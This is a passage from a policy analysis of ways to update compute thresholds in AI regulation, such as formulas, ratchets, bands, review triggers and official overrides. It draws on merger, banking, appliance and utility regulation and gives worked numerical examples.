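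The case for judgment is clearest when the trend breaks suddenly. If a new training method cut the compute needed for dangerous capabilities tenfold within months, a threshold pegged to the largest run would miss the change, and an efficiency index would show it only after researchers had collected enough models to measure it. Officials could act on one well-documented case if the law let them act quickly. US agencies may skip the comment period or the waiting period before a rule takes effect for "good cause". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception to drop the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

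The supercomputer controls show why someone must be able to replace the metric. An index that raised the threshold every year would have kept it current for as long as the law existed, without anyone having to notice that theoretical operations per second had stopped being a useful metric.

Officials can do this only if their powers are broad enough. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figures but not substitute another measure. Such limits have mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an agency authorized only to update a compute threshold might be unable to use another factor in response to a breakthrough. The EU gave the Commission more room by letting it add benchmarks and indicators.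 The drawback of a very broad power is that unelected officials would decide which models the law regulates at all.

Legislatures can replace a bad formula too, but doing so takes time and can leave lasting unfairness. In 1972 Congress adopted an automatic formula for Social Security benefits. Kelley and Humphreys recount how unexpectedly high inflation interacted badly with the formula and raised costs, while a recession and other trends weakened the system's finances. By 1977 the reserves were within a few years of running out, and Congress introduced a less generous formula for people born from 1917 on, while those born earlier kept the old one. Two people with similar careers and birthdays a few days apart could then receive quite different pensions, a gap known as the "notch". High inflation in the following years made the gap much wider than the assumptions behind the 1977 law implied.

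Replacing a compute formula would create a similar divide between models trained before and after the change, though a short transition would matter less for models that stay in use for a year or two than for pensions that last decades. The more troubling difference is that a mistake in a compute formula would be harder to notice. Everyone could see the pension reserves shrinking, but if a formula sets the compute threshold too high, a model goes unexamined, and there may be no sign of trouble until it causes harm.

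### Accountability for the decision and for the number

An official who changes a threshold can be asked to justify the change. Under the US procedure, the agency must respond to public comments, and companies can challenge the result in court. A formula gives the public a different kind of control, because anyone can check the agency's arithmetic. But no official has to defend the result, which Weaver's account of blame suggests is often why legislators find formulas attractive.

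Official accountability works well when officials make a decision but poorly when they fail to make one. The EU, for example, has not said whether it has considered and rejected a change. Requiring officials to publish a reasoned decision at set intervals, even a decision to change nothing, would largely solve this problem.

A formula that depends on a private organization's estimates has a more serious problem. Suppose a law pegged the threshold to Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run. The regulator would have to copy the figure and could not change it. A developer who thought it wrong could complain to the regulator, which did not produce it, or to Epoch, which made no legal decision. Epoch could change its methods without consulting anyone or giving the public the kind of explanation that courts require from an agency. It could also stop publishing. Its last full count of large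 models dates from mid-2025, so in October 2026 a law covering the ten largest models would be relying on a list more than a year old.

The figure a regulator uses might also leave out compute that the law counts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that estimates typically include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU counts later training as well.

Giving the estimates legal force could also change them. Epoch can now publish a speculative figure, label it as such and correct it later with little harm to anyone. If that figure determined which companies had to report incidents or pay for audits, those companies would have reason to press for corrections in their favor, fund rival estimates or threaten legal action. A small research organization might respond by publishing less. The Department of Commerce, which supplies the figures for the merger thresholds,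 has a public budget and official standing to help it withstand such pressure.

A regulator could reduce these problems by letting developers correct the private estimate with their records, then adopting it as its own with published reasons. Companies could then challenge the decision, and the agency would have to defend it. But someone at the agency would have to judge whether the estimate was good enough to use, so the threshold would no longer change without an official decision.

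## Thresholds that move one way and thresholds that move both ways

The legislature can restrict the direction in which a compute threshold moves, whether a formula or an official changes it. An upward-only rule lets the threshold rise but never fall, and a downward-only rule does the reverse. A two-way rule lets the threshold follow the index or the evidence in either direction.

People use "ratchet" both for a threshold that can only rise and for one that can only fall, so the two are easy to confuse. Raising a compute threshold releases models from the law, so an upward-only ratchet can only loosen regulation. With many other standards, a higher number makes the law stricter, as when a government raises the minimum efficiency of air conditioners and manufacturers have to build better ones. An environmental lawyer who asks for a ratchet usually wants protection that can only get stronger,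 which for compute means a threshold that can only fall.

### Ratchets and floors

A true ratchet never lets the threshold fall below the previous year's value. A floor at the original value is weaker, because it lets the threshold lose earlier increases as long as it doesn't fall below its starting point. If a formula on its own would give 100, 130, 90 and 110 in successive years, a ratchet would set the threshold at 100, 130, 130 and 130, while a floor would set it at 100, 130, 100 and 110.

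| Rule | This year's threshold | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | The formula's value | 100 | 130 | 90 | 110 |
| Upward-only ratchet | The formula's value or last year's threshold, whichever is higher | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Floor at the original value | The formula's value or the original threshold, whichever is higher | 100 | 130 | 100 | 110 |
| Downward-only ratchet | The formula's value or last year's threshold, whichever is lower | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

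If 100 stands for 10^25 FLOP, the upward-only threshold is still 1.3 × 10^25 in year 2, while the formula gives 9 × 10^24. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt, although it used a third more compute than the formula's value. With the floor, the threshold would be 10^25 and would cover the model.

Careless wording can produce an even looser rule. If the law tells an agency to raise last year's threshold by the index's percentage increase and to ignore decreases, the index's recovery from 90 to 110 counts as new growth. The threshold then rises from 130 to 130 × 110 ÷ 90 ≈ 159 in year 3, higher than the index has ever been.

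### The merger thresholds fell twice

US merger notification thresholds can move both ways. Their formula comes from section 8 of the Clayton Act, under which thresholds "shall be increased (or decreased)" each year with GNP. The notification thresholds have nearly always increased. Their decrease in 2021 was only the second, after one in 2010, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2021).

The main threshold was $65.2 million for 2009 and $63.4 million for 2010, according to the Federal Trade Commission's notices. By 2011 it was $66.0 million, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2011). The Commission lowered it again in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, and raised it to $101 million the following year.

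| Fall | Year before | Year of the fall | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $65.2 million | $63.4 million (−2.8%) | $66.0 million |
| 2021 | $94 million | $92 million (−2.1%) | $101 million |

An upward-only ratchet would have kept the threshold at $65.2 million in 2010 and $94 million in 2021. Both times, the formula exceeded the old peak a year later, so the ratchet would have made no further difference. The compounding version would have left out both falls but counted both recoveries in full, so the 2026 threshold would be about $140.7 million instead of $133.9 million.

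When a threshold falls, it covers deals that had been exempt. Mondaq's *Size of Transaction Threshold is lowered for the first time* pointed out in 2010 that deals worth between $63.4 million and $65.2 million could now require notification. Companies had little time to adapt in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission published the lower threshold on February 2 and it took effect on March 4. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Announces Decreased HSR Filing Thresholds for 2021* (2021) attributes the fall to the effect of COVID-19 on GNP and explains that the old threshold still applied to deals that closed before March 4.

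A $93 million deal was therefore exempt if it closed on March 3 but could require notification if it closed a day later, even if the companies had agreed on it months before. Congress accepted this uncertainty so that the threshold would follow the economy. But the drops were small and notification is a one-time duty, so the merger record provides little evidence of how developers would cope if a compute threshold fell by a factor of three.

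### "Percentage increase, if any"

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) annual notice also contains a rule that appears to let amounts rise but not fall. It applies to the fees companies pay when they notify the government of a merger. The FTC said in 2021 that these fees had not been adjusted for inflation in more than a decade, and Congress indexed them in December 2022. In the 2026 notice, the fees follow the "percentage increase, if any" in consumer prices. The deal sizes that determine which fee applies follow the "percentage change" in GNP, which can be negative.

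The words "if any" suggest a ratchet, but the year of comparison makes the rule a floor. The fee statute measures every increase from the year ending September 30, 2022, not from the previous year. Suppose prices were 10% above their 2022 level one year and only 8% above it the next. The largest fee, originally $2.25 million, would be:

- $2,250,000 × 1.10 = $2,475,000 in the first year
- $2,250,000 × 1.08 = $2,430,000 in the next

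The fee would fall by $45,000. The words "if any" would matter only if prices dropped below their 2022 level, in which case the fee would stay at its original amount.

The published fees fit this reading. Raising the original amounts by about 9.4% once and rounding to the nearest $5,000, as the statute requires, gives all six fees in the 2026 notice. The smallest fee rose from $30,000 to $35,000. If the FTC had added about 3% each year to the previous year's rounded fee, the smallest fee would have rounded back to $30,000 every time.

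The bill's history offers weaker support. In an earlier text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2022), the fees "shall be increased each year", which could suggest that each increase is added to the last. The enacted version leaves out "each year", though Congress may have cut the phrase only to tidy the sentence.

The FTC may not adjust the fees if the increase since 2022 is less than 1%, so it is unclear what would happen if prices fell back to 0.5% above their 2022 level. The fees could either return to their original amounts or stay where they had been the year before. The second reading would turn the 1% floor into a ratchet in that case. Consumer prices would have to fall a long way for this to matter. A compute index could easily swing that far, since the largest training runs, at fivefold yearly growth, grow by 9.4% in about three weeks. An AI statute therefore needs to specify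 which earlier value the agency starts from.

### Ratchets keep the largest error

Economists measure GNP well, so a fall in the merger thresholds usually means the economy shrank. An index of AI progress can also fall because the previous estimate was too high. A two-way rule corrects that error at the next update, but an upward-only ratchet keeps it.

Suppose the correct threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, and each estimate of it is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 2.2. That was Epoch AI's average error when it inferred compute from test scores. The first high estimate raises an upward-only threshold to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where it stays. The chance of this happening is 50% after one update, 87.5% after three and 97% after five. With quarterly updates, it reaches 94% within a year. Updating more often therefore makes an upward-only threshold less accurate, even though it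 improves the accuracy of a two-way threshold.

Fast growth hides the ratchet's tendency to keep a threshold too high. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the agency updates yearly, growth outweighs even the worst swing between two estimates (2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84), so the ratchet never has a decrease to block. With quarterly updates, the runs grow only about 1.5-fold between estimates, and the ratchet would often block a decrease. A threshold that is 2.2 times too high would then take about six months to become correct, and would never become correct if growth stopped.

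If a threshold can only move down, the agency cannot correct the opposite error of setting it too low. Suppose an agency estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 16-fold a year and cuts the threshold from 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP after the first year. It then finds that the true rate is threefold, which would have put the threshold at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The agency cannot raise the threshold, and efficiency gains would not justify the lower number until about two and a half years after the start. Until then, the law would cover developers whose models never reached the level of capability that the original threshold represented.

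Legislators could let the agency reverse a change that resulted from a mistake in the data. But someone would then have to distinguish a corrected estimate from a real change in the index, and companies would have reason to present every unwelcome change as a mistake.

### "Largest run to date" is already a ratchet

A threshold pegged to the largest training run to date can only rise, even without a special clause, because a later, smaller run can't lower the record. One tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold would stay there even if the largest run of the following year took only 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

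A threshold pegged to the largest training run of the past twelve months would fall to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cover a new model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas a threshold that can only rise would exempt that model even though it would be among the larger ones of its year. Developers could well choose smaller runs, as OpenAI did when it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

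The wording matters most after an exceptional run. If one company trained a model ten times the size of Grok 4 and nobody matched it, a threshold based on the record "to date" could leave only that model covered for years. A twelve-month window would limit this to a year, so a legislature that wants to cover the leading models of the day should prefer the window. Legislatures that choose "to date" may not realize that this wording can never lower the threshold.

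### Reliance, precaution and accuracy

The case for an upward-only threshold is that developers can rely on it. A company that plans a model below the threshold knows that the threshold won't later fall and bring the model under the law. This matters when a training run takes months and the model stays in use for years. Some duties also can't be fulfilled late. A developer that becomes subject to the law after training can still evaluate its model, but it can no longer protect the model's weights against theft during the training run.

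This argument supports protecting models that exist or are already in training. It gives much less support to an upward-only rule for future models, because a company that has not started training can still change its plans. Advance notice of a lower threshold would give companies most of the certainty and still let the regulator respond to more efficient methods.

Supporters of a downward-only rule can appeal to precaution. If officials raise the threshold and a newly exempt developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, lowering the threshold again won't undo the release. If the threshold is too low, the main loss is money and staff time.

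A regulator with too many models to examine can miss the dangerous ones. Erben and colleagues warn that any reduction in the threshold would significantly increase the number of covered models, and under a downward-only rule the regulator could never undo the reduction. Officials who know this would want more proof before each reduction, so a rule meant to encourage caution could delay the reductions its supporters want.

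A two-way rule allows the threshold to be lowered for reasons such as efficiency gains and raised for reasons such as society's adaptation to AI. A one-way rule would exclude some of these reasons in advance. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in either direction. But under a two-way rule, developers have to plan for changes either way, and both supporters and opponents of a change have reason to keep lobbying after every decision.

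An upward-only rule is unsuitable for a threshold meant to track a constant level of capability, and so is a downward-only rule for one meant to stay a constant distance from the largest training runs while those runs are growing. A one-way rule does the least harm when it points in the direction the threshold is expected to move. But it then constrains the regulator only when the trend reverses or someone has made a mistake, which is when the regulator most needs to move the threshold back.

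### A tightening ratchet for appliances

When the US Congress amended the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1987, it barred the Department of Energy from weakening its efficiency standards for household appliances, so the standards could only stay the same or tighten. In January 2001 the department raised the minimum for central air conditioners from 10 to 13 on a scale of cooling per unit of electricity. A new administration tested the rule in 2002 by lowering the minimum to 12, because it considered 13 too costly for consumers and manufacturers.

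In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against the department, holding that the ban on weakening a standard applied from the day the department published the standard, even though manufacturers did not have to comply until 2006. The decision had a practical effect because, for the same cooling, an air conditioner rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10, while one rated 12 uses 17% less.

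Critics object that such a rule also preserves bad standards. In 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to the department that efficiency standards had made dishwashers much slower. Because the department could not relax the standard, in 2020 it created a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle in under an hour, and left that class without a standard. Environmental and consumer groups objected that this evaded the ban on relaxing standards.

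A downward-only compute threshold would invite similar maneuvers. A regulator barred from raising the threshold could, for example, stop counting the compute used for synthetic data, which would exempt some of the models that a higher threshold would have exempted, but with less public attention. To be effective, the downward-only rule would also have to cover how compute is counted, but the counting rules need to change as training methods do.

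Before tightening an appliance standard, the department has to find that the new one is technologically feasible and economically justified. It can still be wrong, as critics say it was about dishwashers, but it has examined each change that it can't undo. If a downward-only threshold automatically followed an efficiency index, an estimation error could become permanent without any official having reviewed it.

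### Lower thresholds and older models

Unless the law provides otherwise, a lower threshold also applies to models trained years earlier. This is largely why Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, would try other regulatory tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

One such tool is the Commission's power to designate a single model. It suits a small number of unusually capable models whose developers keep control of the weights. It works less well if many developers can train such models cheaply, because officials have to find and assess each one, and by then its developer may already have published the weights. A threshold gives officials notice before training, so the case for keeping it high depends on how quickly they can identify capable models that fall below it.

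The concern about older models is justified. The next table uses the earlier example of a threshold that falls from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over three years as efficiency improves threefold a year. Each of the four models took 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Year of training | Effective compute, in starting-year FLOP | Covered if the final threshold applies to all models? | Covered if the threshold of its training year applies? |
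|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Year 1 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Year 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Year 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

Only the model from year 3 exceeds the original capability level of 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. If the regulator applied the final, lower threshold to every model, it would also regulate three models that never reached that level. It could avoid this by applying the lower threshold only to models trained after the start of year 3.

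But a cut-off date can exempt too much if the regulator has waited a long time to lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP until year 3. A model trained in year 2 with 9 × 10^24 FLOP was below it, although its effective compute was 8.1 × 10^25, about eight times the original level. The cut-off date would permanently exempt that model, while a year-3 model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be covered despite having less than a seventh of its effective compute. A cut-off date therefore works best if the regulator lowers the threshold often and in small steps.

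Another option is to bring older models in gradually, using the threshold that would have been right when developers trained them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act similarly lets a director stay for a year if the company's growth makes the director ineligible to serve. Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A grace period protects developers who relied on the old rule without permanently exempting dangerous models.

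Any cut-off also needs a date that outsiders can verify. A merger closes on one documented day, but a model's development can continue for years. Erben and colleagues expect that date requirements would significantly complicate the rules and might still miss frontier capabilities. They also note that frequent updates make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified version of an old one.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the cut-off date and afterwards used another 5 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. If the rule uses the date of the original training, the improved model stays exempt from the lower threshold, however capable it has become. If the rule uses the date of the latest update, even a minor security fix would make the model subject to the lower threshold, so the developer would have a reason not to release the fix.

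Legislators could set a minimum size for updates that count as new training. The EU uses one third of the original compute for companies that modify someone else's model. Here, that share would put the minimum at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times what the developer added. Even the post-training that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1 would not have counted, because it used only about 20% of the original compute. A much lower minimum would cover such improvements, but the regulator would have to revise that number too as post-training methods became more efficient.

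## Designs that combine a formula with official judgment

A legislature can combine a formula with official judgment to update a compute threshold. It can let a formula move the threshold and have officials correct the result, or let officials choose the threshold and use a formula to limit how far or how late they move it. Regulators of British energy networks and American banks already combine the two, though the amounts they adjust change by only a few percent a year.

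### A formula that applies unless officials object

Under an override rule, an agency publishes the formula's result by a set date each year. Officials then have a limited time, say 60 days, to replace it with another number and give their reasons. If they do nothing, the formula's number takes effect.

An override rule protects against inaction. The EU threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP for two years with no published decision to keep it. Under an override rule, the formula would have changed the threshold unless officials gave reasons for keeping it. But an agency with too few staff to revise a threshold may also have too few to notice that the formula has gone wrong, and a mistaken increase would then take effect because nobody objected. The legislature could require an official's approval for any large increase, though this would bring back some of the delay.

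The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, adopted a rule with a strong default in late 2025. Many of its requirements apply only to banks above a certain size in dollars, so inflation alone could bring a bank under them. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* ties most of the amounts it covers to a consumer price index for wage earners:

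new threshold = amount on January 1, 2026 × (1 + price change since then)

The first adjustment takes effect on October 1, 2027, and others follow every two years. If prices rise more than 8% in the year after an adjustment, the next one comes a year early. The FDIC will announce each new amount without asking for comments, and the amount changes on October 1 even if the FDIC fails to publish it.

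The thresholds do not fall when the index does, but a fall delays the next increase. Suppose prices are 6% above their starting level in 2027, 4% above it in 2029 and 10% above it in 2031. A $5 billion threshold would rise to $5.3 billion in 2027, stay there in 2029 although the formula gives $5.2 billion, and rise to $5.5 billion in 2031. This upward-only ratchet measures growth from the starting level, whereas a looser version would count every recovery as new growth. The FDIC chose this design because deflation has been rare and it did not want to burden banks that had not grown in real terms, but it may reconsider if deflation persists.

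The FDIC uses a different rule for the size limits for small banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on lending to local communities. It adjusts these limits every year. In its notice for 2026, the FDIC explained that it was adjusting them because the yearly change in the index was "non-zero", which suggests that the limits can also fall.

Before indexing its audit thresholds, the FDIC reset them by judgment. It doubled the size at which a bank needs a yearly independent audit, from $500 million to $1 billion. At that level the requirement covers about 1,000 banks, as it did in 1993. The FDIC also raised the threshold for assessing a bank's internal financial controls from $1 billion to $5 billion. Consumer prices had only about doubled in 30 years, so inflation can explain the first increase but not the second. For the second, the FDIC looked at the share of banks the requirement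 had originally covered, about 7%. A legislature could do the same for AI, first correcting a poorly chosen threshold and then indexing it.

Officials also decided which measure the thresholds should follow. Some banks wanted to use gross domestic product, which had risen 299% in 30 years while the price index rose 111%. The FDIC replied that many of its rules target banks of a certain size, not a certain size relative to the economy. It rejected an index of the banking industry's total assets partly because a few very large banks could dominate it. A threshold pegged to the largest training run has this weakness to a greater degree, because a single run sets it.

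The FDIC cannot easily override its index. To depart from it, the agency would normally have to amend the rule and ask for comments again. That process is tolerable when prices rise 3% a year, but regulators would need a faster way to override a compute formula that was wrong by a factor of two a year.

### A choice within a band

A formula can also set a range within which officials choose the threshold. The law might require a threshold between one twentieth and one fifth of the compute used in the largest training run. If that run were Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, officials could choose anything from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They could pick a low threshold if evaluations showed serious risks, or a high one if they had more models than they could examine.

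A band limits how much a company can gain by lobbying and how much damage one bad decision can do. If the law also moves the threshold to the nearest edge of the band whenever it falls outside, the band keeps the threshold from becoming badly out of date. Suppose officials choose 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then do nothing while the largest run grows to 2 × 10^27. The band now starts at 10^26, so the threshold rises to that level.

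The band fails when the right threshold lies outside it. If algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year since August 2024, a threshold that held capability constant would now be about 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the band, so officials could not choose it. Widening the band to include that threshold would leave almost no limit on their discretion.

### Reviews triggered by a count

A law can leave the threshold unchanged until the number of covered models passes a set level, and then require a review. A trigger of 50 models above 10^25 FLOP would have led to a review in early 2026 under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, which rises from 45 such models at the end of 2025 to 77 a year later. Officials would not have to review the threshold in a year when few new models crossed it.

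The number of covered models is fairly easy to obtain, because developers already have to notify the regulator of them. The count should exclude minor versions of the same model, or a developer could force a review by releasing many of them. But the trigger responds only to a threshold that covers too many models. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, the count may stay the same. A second trigger could require a review when a model below the threshold matches the test results of the leading models above it, but the regulator would have to test models that developers don't have to report. Both triggers also need a deadline for the decision, because a review alone doesn't change the threshold.

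The FDIC considered a related design in which a threshold would change only once inflation raised the formula's result to a preset level. Some banks liked knowing the next amount in advance and avoiding small changes. The FDIC rejected the idea because banks would have had to track inflation to work out when the next change would come. AI developers must plan a training run months ahead, so the date of a change matters to them as much as the new amount.

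### Steps and guidance announced in advance

The law might schedule increases in the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2027, 10^26 a year later and 3 × 10^26 in 2029, and let officials cancel any step at least six months before it is due. Developers would know the schedule before buying chips, and nobody could change it by announcing a large training run.

A schedule relies on a forecast, which may be wrong. If the largest known run in 2029 were still Grok 4's, a threshold of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be 60% of that run's compute. Only two models with published estimates, Grok 4 and Grok-3, exceed that threshold, and both come from the same company. The power to cancel a step is therefore essential, but it works only if someone at the agency checks the forecast in time.

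The projected ranges that Erben and colleagues would have regulators publish, known as forward guidance, are a looser version of a schedule. Starting from 10^26 FLOP and growing four- to fivefold a year, the range would be:

- After one year: 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP
- After two years: 1.6 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP
- After three years: 6.4 × 10^27 to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP

The top of the range is only 25% above the bottom after one year but almost double it after three, so guidance is most useful over the few months of a training run. Officials can still depart from it after a breakthrough, leaving developers who relied on it with no remedy.

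A minimum interval between changes gives developers more certainty about the threshold. Erben and colleagues also recommend half-yearly reviews, so if the interval were a year, at most every second review could change the threshold. If the law makes an exception for emergencies, it has to define them narrowly, or companies and officials would use the exception to avoid the interval whenever they disliked the threshold.

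### A lapse date, and British price caps

The most direct way to force a decision is to set an expiry date for the threshold. A law could apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP until the end of 2028 and require officials to set a new one by then. The incentives depend on what happens if they miss the deadline. If all duties end, developers who dislike the law have reason to obstruct the decision. If the threshold drops to a much lower fallback, developers have reason to press for a decision, but officials can use the threat of that fallback to get a number they could not otherwise justify. A fallback to a formula favors neither side as clearly, if the formula gives a sensible result.

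British utility regulation combines an expiry date with an index. Since the 1980s, regulators have limited what monopoly utilities may charge with a formula of this kind:

new cap = old cap × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the efficiency improvement that the regulator expects each year. With inflation at 3% and X at 1%, a cap of £100 rises to £102. The plain formula also lowers the cap whenever inflation is below X, even if inflation is positive. If prices fell by 1%, the £100 cap would fall by 2%, to £98.

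The energy regulator, Ofgem, now limits the revenue of gas and electricity networks through a more elaborate system. Ashurst, a law firm, reports that Ofgem set the efficiency factor at 1% a year for the current period and applies it to the spending it allows each company. A separate index adjusts the allowances for real price effects, which occur when some of a network's costs rise faster or slower than general inflation.

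The previous controls expired on March 31, 2026, and the new ones last for five years, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. During those five years the indexes apply without a new decision on the method, and then officials set the terms again. Vox Markets, a financial news site, reports that the latest reset included changes to limit the effect of high inflation on companies' returns. Officials evidently wanted to correct a result of indexing, and the expiry of the old controls let them do it. Companies could also ask for more money at the reset. They proposed £33 billion of spending, and Ofgem cut about £4.5 billion.

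The British formula assigns what statisticians can measure to the index and what they have to estimate to officials. A compute threshold could be built the same way:

new threshold = old threshold × growth of the largest run ÷ X

Here X would be an allowance for algorithmic efficiency. If the largest run grew fivefold and officials set X at 2, the threshold would rise 2.5-fold. This would be an explicit compromise between holding the threshold's distance from the frontier constant and holding capability at the threshold constant, though it would do neither. Officials could change X as evidence improved, without renegotiating the rest of the formula.

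But the British timetable would not work for AI, because errors in X would compound much faster. If a utility's true efficiency gain is 2% a year and the regulator assumes 1%, the cap is about 5% too high after five years. If the right X for a compute threshold is 4 and officials use 2, the threshold is twice as high as it should be after one year and 32 times as high after five.

The review is also slow. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) records that companies submitted plans in December 2024 for a period starting in April 2026. Ofgem published draft decisions in July 2025 and final ones that December. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest training run would have grown about eightfold between the submission of the plans and the start of the period. For the next control on local electricity networks, Oxera's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026) reports that Ofgem settled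 the method in May 2026, almost two years before the control begins.

### Safeguards on official discretion

All of these designs leave officials some discretion, and legislators may fear how officials will use it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) address those fears in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted to a group advising California on AI policy. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, but wrote in their own names. They identify three obstacles to updating: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to make updates.

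To prevent overreach, they recommend a purpose clause, which states what later changes may and may not do. It could limit the law to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. It could also require the regulator to exclude models that it is confident pose little risk. Such a clause would stop an agency from using a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. The wording matters because a clause that covers only the most advanced models would prevent officials from lowering the threshold to reach a small, efficient model, while a clause based on harm would allow it.

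The law should also name the criteria and data that officials must consider. For an AI threshold, the data might include the number of covered models, evaluation results and the compute of recent training runs. Naming these also helps in court. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2024) explains that a US law that gives an agency specific guidance is less open to the objection that Congress has handed over its legislative power.

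Arnold and Bernardo want reviews at regular intervals, with a fixed procedure and timetable, so that changes are predictable. The body that updates the threshold should have access to experts and enough capacity to act between reviews when necessary. Companies and the public should get notice of a change and a chance to comment.

Existing laws contain only some of these safeguards. California's SB 53 requires the reviews and sets criteria for them but doesn't let officials change the compute threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but sets no review date and few criteria.

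Notice and comment also slows revisions. The FDIC took comments once on the formula and does not take them on each later adjustment. It received more than 100 letters on its July 2025 proposal, and Billingsley (2025) put the final version to the board on November 18 in *Final Rule regarding Adjusting and Indexing Part 363*. An AI agency could likewise skip comments on routine changes and take them on overrides, where officials have made a choice that others may want to dispute. Emergency overrides could take effect before the agency hears comments, then lapse after six months unless it has heard comments and confirmed them.

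### Correcting single cases

The threshold can be less exact if officials can correct misclassifications one model at a time. The EU AI Act lets a provider rebut the presumption for a model above 10^25 FLOP and lets the Commission designate a model below it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a similar design, in which compute determines which models the government tests and only the test results lead to restrictions.

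Officials can more reliably exempt a model that the threshold wrongly covers than add one that it wrongly exempts. The provider of a wrongly covered model knows about the error, has the evidence and saves money by coming forward. The provider of a wrongly exempted model has no reason to tell anyone, so officials have to find the model themselves. If both corrections are available, it is therefore safer to set the threshold somewhat too low than somewhat too high.

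That holds only while the regulator can keep up with exemption requests. Suppose 80 models exceed the threshold and only 15 are close to the frontier. Up to 65 providers could then ask for an exemption, and at two weeks of work per request, one official would need about two and a half years to review them all. With that many requests, raising the threshold takes less work than reviewing exemptions one by one.

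Timing also limits both corrections. A provider that already knows its model will exceed the threshold has to notify the Commission before training. Erben and colleagues point out that the provider may then find it hard to show that the model poses no systemic risk, since the model does not exist yet. It could compare the planned design with existing models. Designation usually comes after officials have seen what the model can do, which is too late to protect the weights during training.

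A regulator can exempt a model without fully examining it. Arnold and Bernardo describe choices about who decides, how much evidence is needed, how long the exemption lasts and whether it takes effect automatically. Some duties could lapse once hardly anyone uses a model, or after it has been on the market for months without adding to a particular risk. In clear cases, a provider could certify the facts itself and be exempt unless the regulator objected within a month. This would save staff time, but the regulator would need to check a sample of the certificates to discourage false ones.

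### A capped peg from 2024 to 2026

A pegged threshold with a limit on yearly changes shows how much work a combined design leaves for officials. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and an agency updates it each spring. The agency aims for one tenth of the largest known training run, but can change the threshold by no more than a factor of three a year. The largest known runs at the 2025 and 2026 updates are Grok-3 and Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

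| Update | Largest known run (FLOP) | Target | Highest number the cap allows | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | 1 × 10^25 (starting value) |
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

In 2025 the cap keeps the threshold below its target. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4 × 10^25, therefore stay covered, though they would not be under an uncapped peg. In 2026 the cap allows the threshold to reach its target, and all three models are no longer covered. Officials would then have to decide whether any of them was still widely used or dangerous enough to designate. For Llama, whose weights anyone can download, they would also have to decide which duties could still have any effect.

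The cap is most useful when one run is far larger than the rest. If a developer completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP before the 2027 update, the target would jump to 5 × 10^26, but the threshold would rise only to 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 and Grok-3 would remain covered, and officials would have a year to decide whether the new run should count.

The same cap becomes a problem if growth is fast and steady. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from 2026, they would reach 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP in 2029, but the threshold could rise only to 1.35 × 10^27, falling from a tenth of the largest run to about a forty-sixth. Officials would need the power to raise the cap, or the threshold would simply triple every year.

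Someone also has to confirm that the inputs are accurate. If an audit in mid-2026 found that both Grok estimates were too high by a factor of 2.2, the largest run would be about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the target 2.3 × 10^25. The cap would allow the threshold to fall that far, but an official would have to accept the audit, and the law would have to specify whether models released in the meantime become subject to the lower threshold. An undisclosed run larger than any known run would leave the threshold too low, and the agency could not correct it until it learned of the run.

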